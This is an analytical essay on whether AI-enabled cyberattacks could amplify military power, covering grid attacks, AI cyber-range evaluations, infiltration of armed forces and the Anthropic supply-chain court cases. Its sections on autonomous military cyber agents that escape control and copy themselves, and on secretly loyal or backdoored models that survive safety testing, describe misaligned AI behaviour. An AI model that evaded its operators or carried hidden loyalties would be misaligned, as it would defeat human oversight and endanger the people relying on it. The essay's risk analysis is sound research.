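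The bureau did not identify the hackers or their victims, and it announced no arrests. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether criminals or states ran the campaigns, how often they succeeded, or how much damage they did. Skinner also notes that outages had disrupted Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies some weeks earlier. Officials attributed most of these to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. The timing of the outages is not evidence that AI attacks caused them.

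Microsoft has described an AI-assisted intrusion at an internet provider. The attackers accessed subscribers' records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The speed suggests software was doing most of the work at that stage, but it doesn't show how long people had spent preparing or whether they chose the provider for a reason.

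### Faster and cheaper, but new in kind?

The NCSC's findings support a serious objection to the claim that AI-enabled cyber attacks amplify military power. If AI only makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, it may enrich criminals without giving anyone a new military option. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, similarly says that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

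Scale helps a criminal much more than a commander, because a criminal can choose among many victims. Suppose an AI has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a well-defended organisation. A criminal who attacks 100 of them has an 87 per cent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A commander who needs one particular network on one particular night still has a 2 per cent chance. Trying again may help, but each failure can alert the defenders. The hackers in the espionage campaign had the same advantage as the criminal, because they tried about 30 organisations and a few successes were enough to be useful.

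There are also reasons to expect the attacks to change. In the autumn, attackers often used cheap models, while the original research that impressed AISI came from frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for only a week when the NCSC reported that the attacks were not novel, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. The attacks so far are therefore a poor guide to what attackers could do with an unrestricted model as capable as Astra. How soon they get one depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up and how well developers protect their own models.

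Investigators also see only the attacks that somebody detects. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its model, which left records on its systems. A government running its own model, or an open-weight one, on its own computers would leave no such records with an outside company. Noisy and unoriginal attacks are the easiest to catch, so the known cases probably make attackers look less inventive than they are. This is a reason for caution about the NCSC's finding, but it is not evidence that more sophisticated attacks have gone undetected.

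A defence that relies on people to respond will fail even against a familiar attack if the intruder finishes before anyone reads the first alert. That speed could matter in war, when an attacker may need to disable a network for only a few hours. It matters less to a state that has months to prepare, because it can already work slowly and carefully without AI.

The results on Zero Energy weaken John Halstead's 2025 argument that AI would struggle with the diverse tasks and unfamiliar settings of an attack on the most important infrastructure. The Astra models have since worked for many hours on an unfamiliar network with no planted attack route, and overcome obstacles that AISI had not designed for them to solve. But Zero Energy was an office network whose machines did not control any physical equipment, and an attacker would need more than administrator access to such a network to cut off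 a city's electricity.

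## Attacks on power grids

A report that hackers have "hit the grid" can mean any of four things, which differ enormously in difficulty and harm. In rising order, the hackers may have:

1. entered a power company's office network, which holds its email, accounts and staff records;
2. reached its control systems, which run the generators, pumps and switches;
3. caused a local outage, in which a city or district loses power for some hours;
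4. caused a long regional blackout, in which many millions of people lose power for days.

Success at one stage of an attack on a power grid does not guarantee success at the next. A power company's office network is much like any other company's, and AI models can now take over some networks of this kind on their own. Control systems vary from site to site, and companies usually keep them at least partly separate from the office network. An attacker who reaches them still has to understand the equipment well enough to interrupt the supply, and engineers will then try to restore it, by hand if necessary. To black out a region for days, attackers would have to succeed in many places at about the same time and cause damage that engineers could not quickly repair.

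Break-ins are much more common than outages. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid by March 2026. But Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting under-secretary of energy, told McDonnell that hackers had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting for a useful moment to act, which is known as pre-positioning. In Britain, the head of the NCSC said in June that critical infrastructure of all kinds had suffered 200 attacks in 12 months and blamed states for three-quarters of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

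### The record of attacks

Only a few cyberattacks are known to have caused power outages. All were in Ukraine, unless the disputed Caracas blackout of January 2026 counts.

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Duration | Furthest result | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 | Up to about 6 hours | Local outage | None |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | No official count; about a fifth of Kyiv's demand | About an hour | Local outage | None |
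| Poland, December 2025 | None | No outage | Control systems | Suspected in one program, used against a factory |
| Britain, July 2026 | None | Generator reportedly offline for four days | One generator stopped; control systems possibly reached | None reported |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts that in 2015 a Russian military hacking unit left more than 200,000 people in Ukraine without power for several hours. The usual count is about 225,000 customers, each a home or business with its own meter. The Council on Foreign Relations says the attack hit local distribution, the last stage before electricity reaches consumers. The hackers had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Ukrainian engineers restored power in an afternoon and evening, largely by operating equipment by hand.

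*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as unaided by AI. This is almost certainly correct, because no language model could write useful code at the time. The security company Mandiant later linked Russian hackers to another Ukrainian outage in October 2022, but that outage coincided with missile strikes, and there is no public count of the customers affected.

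The Polish attack was broader but had less effect. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, describes the attack as an attempt to disrupt energy systems. The hackers damaged some control equipment, and operators lost remote contact with some sites, but electricity and heat supplies continued. Investigators blamed Russian state hackers but disagreed about which group.

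Poland's national computer emergency team suspected that a language model had written part of one destructive program. The hackers used that program against a manufacturing company on the same day they attacked the energy sites, and nothing public suggests that AI helped them against those sites. If the suspicion is right, AI saved the program's author a little work. The campaign did not cut off anyone's power.

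### What is known about the British generator

The British case is the most recent and the least certain. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) is based on an August report in the Telegraph. The Financial Times also reported that hackers linked to Iran had forced a small generator offline for four days in July.

The energy department told reporters about an "incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" that posed no risk to the wider system, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Michael Shanks, the energy minister, wrote that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny". Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) says he confirmed that it was a cyber incident. The Jerusalem Post reports that he did not comment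 on who was behind it or when and where it happened.

Cybersecurity Dive goes further and says that officials confirmed a four-day shutdown after an attack linked to Iran, but the official statement it quotes mentions neither the shutdown's length nor the attacker. The cyber incident is well supported, but the four-day figure comes mainly from newspaper reports, and officials have not publicly backed the link to Iran. Iran had a possible motive, because Britain was letting the United States fly what both called defensive missions against Iran from British bases. A hacker group called APT Iran denied that Iran was involved, but its denial is weak evidence either way.

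The NCSC is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators, according to The Irish Times. This is consistent with the generator being too small to be regulated. Officials have not said whether the hackers tampered with the control equipment. The owner could instead have switched the generator off as a precaution after finding hackers in the office network. In that case, the attack would rank at the bottom of the scale.

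No source reports that AI played a part in the July attack. The story appeared within days of an American warning about AI and industrial equipment, but that timing is not evidence of how the attack worked.

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned that attackers were using AI to develop tools against poorly protected industrial controllers in energy and several other sectors. MeriTalk reports that the agencies called this "an active threat". The warning is the clearest official statement so far that attackers are using AI against control systems. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. In these cases AI was helping people write software, which is a smaller role than running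 an operation.

### What $100 billion of damage would take

The most careful public estimate of a catastrophic grid attack comes from *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper estimates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That would be about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded grid cyberattack has caused.

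A rough calculation in customer-hours (the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they go without it) gives a similar answer. It assumes that the average Ukrainian customer in 2015 lost power for three hours, and that each American customer represents 2.5 people, so 100 million people are 40 million customers. A week has 168 hours.

Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 × 3 ≈ 0.7 million customer-hours

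GovAI's scenario: 40,000,000 × 168 ≈ 6.7 billion customer-hours

The scenario is then about 10,000 times as large. If every Ukrainian customer had waited the full six hours, the ratio would be about 5,000. If each of the 100 million people counted as a customer, it would be about 25,000. Better data on the 2015 attack would therefore still leave it thousands of times smaller than the scenario.

On the same measure, the British attack scores zero, because nobody lost power during the four days. The Berlin arson attack of January 2026 scores higher than any of the cyberattacks. If the roughly 47,000 customers affected were without power for two days on average, they lost about 2.3 million customer-hours, more than three times the Ukrainian figure. For small groups, AI-enabled hacking therefore has to be compared with what physical sabotage can already do, as well as with what earlier cyberattacks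 achieved.

The Irish Times notes that people have accused Iran of causing the 2015 Turkish blackout, which left about 70 million people without power for several hours, roughly 250 times as many as the Ukrainian attack. European grid operators investigated and found technical causes, so GovAI has good reason to leave it out. The blackout does show that very large outages happen without an attacker, and that they tend to be short. Keeping 100 million people without power for a week would be much harder than repeating an accident.

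The link between people affected and dollars lost is less certain. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London imagined a cyberattack that cut power to 93 million people across 15 American states, and Fortune (2015) reports that insurers alone could lose more than $71 billion. Since insurance covers only part of such losses, total damage would probably be well above GovAI's $100 billion, even though slightly fewer people would be affected than in GovAI's estimate. Lloyd's called the attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely. Its one-in-200 figure is a standard insurers use to check whether they could survive a bad year, not a measured frequency.

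### No single technical bottleneck

GovAI examined two ways a $100 billion attack on a power grid might unfold and found no narrow technical step that would stop an attacker in both. Testing models on one especially difficult skill may therefore not give reliable early warning. A model could pass such a test and still be of little use for the attack, or fail it and be useful in other ways.

GovAI concludes that attackers are limited mainly by operational capacity. They would have to combine many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A good team might manage any one of these attacks, but few organisations have enough good teams or could coordinate them without being discovered first.

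When an operation has many targets, a moderate improvement in the reliability of each attempt can greatly raise the operation's chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that an operation has 50 targets and fails unless at least 40 attempts succeed. If each attempt has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the operation has about an 8 per cent chance. That rises to 58 per cent if each attempt has an 80 per cent chance, and to 99 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

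Real attempts are not independent. One company that discovers an intruder can warn the rest, and dozens of attempts may then fail together. This becomes more likely the longer an operation takes to prepare. If each of 50 intrusions had a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a month, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰). A state can reduce this risk with patience and skill, but the risk grows with the number of intrusions.

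### Why GovAI prefers a lower threshold

A capability threshold is useful only if new protections can still prevent substantial harm when a model reaches it. GovAI argues that the ability to enable a $100 billion grid attack is a poor threshold, for reasons that differ between weak and strong attackers.

For less skilled attackers, the threshold would come too late, because an AI that let them coordinate attacks on hundreds of sites would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields, and developers should already have acted. Halstead took a similar view in 2025, when he told Transformer that getting into the most secure systems was "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks).

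The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. They refrain largely because they fear retaliation or escalation, at least outside active conflict, so GovAI considers it unclear whether making the attack easier for them would add much risk. This reasoning is less reassuring for the military claim than for peacetime risk assessment, because the claim is mostly about wars and crises, when a government may already have accepted some of those dangers.

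GovAI therefore suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage may give more useful thresholds. It judges these attacks to be qualitatively easier, so more attackers could carry them out, and with less capable AI. Such thresholds would give developers a reason to act sooner, and the added protection would be more likely to make a difference.

The scenario's figures imply damage of about $15 per customer-hour ($100 billion ÷ 6.7 billion). At that rate, an attack would cause $10 billion of damage if it left about 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. The accidental blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. If they were without power for a day on average, the same rate gives damage of about $7 billion, which is within the usual estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the American cost. The rate is therefore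 plausible, and a $10 billion attack would resemble the 2003 blackout.

An attack that needed to last only a day may be qualitatively easier because it would not have to keep the power off through a week of repairs. It would still be about 1,000 times as large as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, so even this lower threshold is far beyond anything hackers have done to a grid. Other kinds of cyberattack, such as NotPetya, have caused damage on this scale.

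GovAI still considers the larger scenario useful for understanding the range of cyber risks to infrastructure. Neither dollar figure measures how much a blackout would help an army.

### Cooling Tower

Several organisations have tested AI on industrial control systems, and the results improved sharply during 2026. One of AISI's cyber ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on technology that The Decoder describes as the kind used in power plants and factories.

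The early results were poor. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models released up to February 2026. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. Claude Mythos Preview also failed in April, but AISI pointed out that it got stuck on the range's ordinary computer network, not on the industrial equipment. Its failure was therefore weak evidence that it was bad at industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish either, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet done so.

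On 13 May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first success. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent, but even one completed run would have shown that the earlier failures did not mark a lasting limit.

Cooling Tower is much easier to attack than a power company. AISI describes its ranges from that period as small and undefended, and it gave the models initial access. On the four-part scale, the success amounts to reaching simulated control systems with that access already provided. No electricity supply depended on the simulation, and no engineers were trying to restore power.

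The Astra models later succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, which suggests that the kind of network that stopped Mythos Preview in April would not stop them now. Despite its name, Zero Energy is unrelated to power supply, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) makes clear.

### Tests by security companies

Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, reported stronger results in October. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in its isolated industrial laboratory, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). ("OT" is operational technology, another name for industrial control systems.) The models started from a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They worked on unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when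 blocked, and moved physical equipment.

This is further along the scale than a plan or a break-in at an office, because the models made machinery move, but it falls short of a local outage. Laboratory tests can show that a model can operate equipment. Whether that causes a blackout also depends on how the rest of the grid and its staff respond.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. The month before, it had announced a product for defending against AI attackers, along with a report on the offensive abilities of 18 American and Chinese models (Booz Allen, 2026). This does not make the test wrong, and AISI's results point in the same direction, but a company that sells protection against AI attackers has little reason to choose a test they would fail.

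Frenos, another security company, tested only AI models' ability to plan attacks. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to particular objectives (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). They ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

| Models in the Frenos test | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
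|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, an open-weight model beat three frontier models. The frontier models' safeguards might have made them refuse tasks, or the testing software might have suited some models better, but Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check these explanations. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the software was relatively simple and that a better version could have raised the scores.

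The open-weight success rate matters most for small groups, because developers cannot withdraw such a model. If each try has a 36.2 per cent chance of success, five independent tries would produce at least one successful plan 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.638⁵). The group would also have to recognise the good plan, which an expert might be able to do but a novice might not.

The Frenos results do not show a real attack reaching even the office network, because nobody carried out the plans. The researchers also supplied information that a real attacker would have to find. An attacker would not get unlimited practice on a live system either. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so a failed attempt might cause some disruption, but it might also alert the operators long before the intended attack.

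Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate known kinds of attack on a model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and so has an interest in the result, the laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had first built software tools to help Claude act on the network. A novice could not have prepared the exercise in the same way, so the result is mainly evidence that AI can speed up the work of experts.

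| Test | What the AI did | Distance from a live grid | Does the tester sell security services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Reached the end of a simulated industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Small simulation, no defenders, initial access provided | No, though a security company helped to build it |
| Booz Allen laboratory | Met every objective in eight scenarios and moved equipment | Isolated laboratory, foothold provided | Yes |
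| Frenos planning tests | Wrote complete plans, with the best models succeeding about 90% of the time | No system attacked, information on targets provided | Yes |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Imitated attacks in three hours | Model of a water plant, tools built by experts | No, though the AI's developer published the result |

SpecterOps, the company that helped AISI, sells such ranges, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Cooling Tower is still the most trustworthy of the four results, though not the most recent, because AISI ran the tests and published the models' failures as readily as their successes.

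Better evidence may come from Stormbreaker, a system for testing AI models in simulated power systems that the US Department of Energy developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department announced it in July in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), but gave no results.

### Could teams of AI agents supply operational capacity?

GovAI argues that a $100 billion attack is out of reach for most attackers, and that argument now depends mainly on their limited operational capacity. In the past, operational capacity meant skilled people, and working on a hundred targets took many of them. An AI agent, a model that can act on a computer and pursue a goal through many steps, costs little to copy. If one agent can do the work of a skilled hacker, the shortage of hackers may no longer limit attackers.

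There is some evidence for this. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an autonomous group of agents that carried out a complete intrusion over several days, crossing several security boundaries. The Chinese state-linked espionage campaign of 2025 also targeted about 30 organisations with little human involvement. Thirty is at the lower end of GovAI's "dozens to hundreds of targets".

But the spies needed only a few successes, and they could take what they found in one network without waiting for the others. A regional blackout would require many successes in the same short period, and the attackers would have to keep each intrusion hidden until all of them were ready.

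Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that AI agents which do well on individual tasks commonly fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix problems they caused themselves. Newer models do better, and the success rate in Irregular's tests of whole attacks rose from 27 to 59 per cent. In the invented operation with 50 targets, a 59 per cent chance of success at each target would give the whole operation almost no chance of succeeding, but another rise of the same size would give it a very good chance.

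Speed could help an attacker as much as reliability. If the 50 intrusions in the earlier example had to stay hidden for a day instead of a month, the chance that all of them went undetected would rise from 8 to about 92 per cent. Booz Allen's 16-minute result suggests that AI can shorten some stages drastically, but the laboratory gave its models a foothold, and a real attacker may need far longer to get one.

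Extra labour from AI agents does not solve every problem for an attacker. The agents need accurate information about each site, and owners keep some of it off any network an outsider can reach. The attacker also has to know whether the plan will work before using it, and a mistaken belief shared by a hundred copies of the same model could ruin the whole operation. A state with engineers and its own test equipment is much more able to catch such a mistake than a small group with a subscription to an AI model.

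No published test appears to have measured this kind of coordination directly. Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen scenarios each tested a model against a single site that nobody was defending. A relevant test would have a team of agents attack many separately defended sites by a common deadline, with defenders who warn one another. Until somebody runs one, it is best to treat GovAI's constraint as real but weakening, most quickly for attackers who already have experts to direct the agents.

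Even if agents removed the constraint, GovAI's preference for a lower threshold would still be justified, because agents could manage a few simultaneous intrusions much sooner than hundreds. The first sign that AI had changed what attackers can do to a grid would therefore more likely be a local outage in a country where hackers had never caused one than a week-long blackout across half a continent.

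## Infiltration of armed forces

An attacker infiltrates a military by getting inside its computers, software or decision-making, whether to spy on it, disrupt its systems, or control its forces or decisions. Spying requires only access that nobody notices. To disrupt a system, the attacker must also know which parts matter and be able to stop them at the right moment. Control is usually harder still, because the infiltrated military's soldiers or machines have to keep doing what the attacker wants.

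Attackers who can intercept or disrupt a military's communications often cannot take control of its forces. In 2009, US officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used cheap software to watch live video from Predator drones, which sent it without encryption. The officials had no evidence that the militants could steer the drones. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack disrupted communications, but it did not let Russia give orders to Ukrainian units.

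The company that trains an AI model influences how it behaves, and an employee with access to the training might too. If armed forces rely on that model, either could gain influence over them without hacking a military network.

### Spying and pre-positioning

The public evidence is strongest for spying. In July 2025 NBC News reported on a memo from the US Department of Homeland Security about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. According to the memo, the group "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024. It took administrators' login details, network diagrams and service members' personal information. It also collected data passing between that network and the Guard's networks in every other state and at least four territories.

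The National Guard Bureau confirmed the breach but said it had not stopped the Guard from carrying out its missions. The hackers spent about nine months inside a military network, and no one has publicly reported that they disrupted it. The stolen login details and diagrams could still make a later attack easier.

Pre-positioning means breaking into a network and keeping the access for disruption in a later conflict. The main public case involves Volt Typhoon, another group that US officials link to China. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies warned that it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, which hosts important American air and naval bases. The group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The US agencies were highly confident that it was preparing to disrupt these services, because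 its targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. China denies involvement in both cases.

Most of Volt Typhoon's known victims were civilian, but military bases buy much of their power, water and communications from civilian companies. Nobody has publicly blamed the group for an outage, so whether its access would work in a war is untested.

Neither official account mentions AI. Volt Typhoon's oldest intrusions began by early 2019, before language models could have helped hackers much. AI might have helped Salt Typhoon with small tasks in 2024, but no public evidence suggests that it did. China evidently did not need AI to break in, though AI could help it read stolen data faster.

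The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that about 50 experts who met in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". They met before the largely automated espionage campaign of late 2025 and before the Astra models. But their explanation, that attackers had little reason to change methods that still worked, fits both Typhoon groups well.

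### Disruption by autonomous agents

A government might build AI agents to disrupt an enemy's systems without human direction, and then lose control of the agents. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this could cause a catastrophe well before anyone builds superintelligence.

They begin with feasibility, judging in 2025 that AI tools could already handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the network and does it. They knew of no fully autonomous military agent in use, and thought the remaining problem was combining existing tools into a reliable system. The case for feasibility is much stronger now, because single models have since taken over entire simulated networks unaided, though no human defenders were there to stop them.

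Dubber and Lazar argue that states will want such agents and will aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services can coerce an opponent. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate even if an enemy had killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. They expect this to appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

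Their case for catastrophe depends most on replication. A drone that escapes its operators eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas a software agent could copy itself to computers around the world. It could also split a large model between machines and store spare copies of each part, so that the model kept working when defenders removed some of them. If there were 1,000 copies of the agent and defenders had an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, they would probably miss about ten, and their chance of finding every copy would be about one in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, a technique that finds one copy may find most of the others, which would make complete removal more likely.

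Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- **Autonomous agents would be too fragile.** They reply that computer networks follow published rules and are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs from 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without adapting to anything.
- **Large models would be too conspicuous to copy.** They point to several breaches in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed, and suggest that an agent could put full copies only on machines with plenty of spare capacity.
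- **Governments could ban such agents.** They think a ban would be hard to verify, since showing inspectors a cyber weapon can make it useless, and that leaked code spreads in a way that nuclear material does not.

The reply about fragility is only partly convincing. WannaCry spread around the world, but a researcher halted most of it within hours by registering a web address that the program checked. The reply about size addresses moving a model more than running one. A capable model needs powerful chips, and their owners may notice someone else using them. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow connections between distant machines would also hamper a distributed agent, but they consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

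They do not fully address a problem with their account of motive. A government can coerce an opponent only if it can also promise to stop, and it can't promise that an agent it doesn't control will stop. The agent might also damage its owner's country, as NotPetya did when it spread back to Russian companies. Both are reasons for a government to control its agents closely, but they matter less to a government that expects to be destroyed anyway, which is the situation a dead hand is designed for.

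Dubber and Lazar's argument is also about civilian infrastructure. An AI agent that disrupted power and water everywhere could do enormous harm without helping any army. To amplify military power, it would have to hit the right military systems at the right time and spare its owner's. That requires the control that Dubber and Lazar expect governments to lose.

### Control through a developer or insider

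Someone who wants to control an army may find it easier to influence the AI it uses than to break into its networks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. AI that replaced soldiers and officials might let a very small group seize power without their cooperation.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI that is loyal to them personally. A few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves. Or someone could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the army but served a company executive, an official or a foreign government. A secret loyalty comes closest to infiltration. It could also spread, because developers use existing models to help build new ones, and a disloyal model might pass on its loyalty.

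An AI's secret loyalty could give someone control of an army only if it survived testing and the army let AI direct forces, rather than just draft documents or sort intelligence. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive testing. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

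In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while the team that could only question the model did not. A military customer that can only question a finished model would be in a similar position. But both experiments involved far simpler aims than loyalty to a person through a long, complicated coup.

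An insider has already changed the behaviour of a major chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that had bypassed its review process. The change affected a public service that xAI ran itself. Users noticed almost at once because the change was so crude, and a competent saboteur would have been more careful. Participants in the 2025 expert meeting also warned that many AI companies had security closer to that of a start-up or university than to that of an organisation holding national secrets, which left them exposed to insiders and undetected intruders. There is no public evidence that anyone has put a secret loyalty into a military AI system.

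### The dispute over Anthropic's influence

US courts have considered whether a supplier's ability to shape its model is itself a security risk. In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began requiring AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow its model, Claude, to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

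A department memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The memo also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told the department before the designation that it had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

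Anthropic held that military decisions belong to the government, but that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare. It said it had no "kill switch" and could not see the department's prompts or access a model after delivery. The restrictions on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this technical account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, noting that the government had offered no evidence against it. Delivered models do not change by themselves, and the department and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it. By then the government had largely dropped its back-door argument, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully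 punished Anthropic for criticising them.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The majority did not consider the absence of a kill switch decisive, because the department would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each of them. Bot Mutiny quotes the ruling's statement that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

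| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court stressed about Anthropic's influence | It cannot access, alter or shut down a delivered model | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
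| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two courts agree more about the technology than their rulings suggest. A supplier can have no access to the model an army uses today and still influence the one it will use next year. The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court read the other law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

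The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and had won a contract worth up to $200 million. The department acted only after negotiations over the contract term failed. Lin gave more weight to officials' public attacks on the company and an email in which the department's negotiator told Anthropic "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation.

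The appeals ruling is good evidence that suppliers influence military AI, but weak evidence for the fear of a coup. The judges did not find that Anthropic had tampered with Claude for hostile purposes or could direct American forces. They deferred to the department on national security and said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. A model that openly refuses a task may disrupt an operation, which gives its maker a veto at most. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for deception and subversion. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, she objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the department dislikes.

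Replacing Anthropic with a supplier that agrees to every lawful use would not remove the underlying risk, because that supplier would still train its own models and an insider could hide something in one. At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description also applies to the technology of Anthropic's competitors. Buying from several suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to control or disable everything, but it would also give attackers more companies to infiltrate.

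On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

### What outsiders can infer

Governments classify most of what they know about break-ins to military systems, whether as victim or attacker, and what becomes public often does so late. The Pentagon waited until 2010 to reveal that a foreign intelligence service had put malicious software on its classified networks in 2008. The National Guard breach became widely known about seven months after it ended, through a memo that was not written for the public. The lack of a public case of AI helping someone disrupt or control an armed force is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

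Evidence from civilian networks is a reasonable guide to a military's ordinary office networks, which handle things like pay, email and supplies. These networks use much of the same commercial software as companies, and people make the same mistakes on them. An AI that can take over a company's network could probably take over a poorly defended military one. This evidence also applies directly to the private companies that supply bases with electricity and communications.

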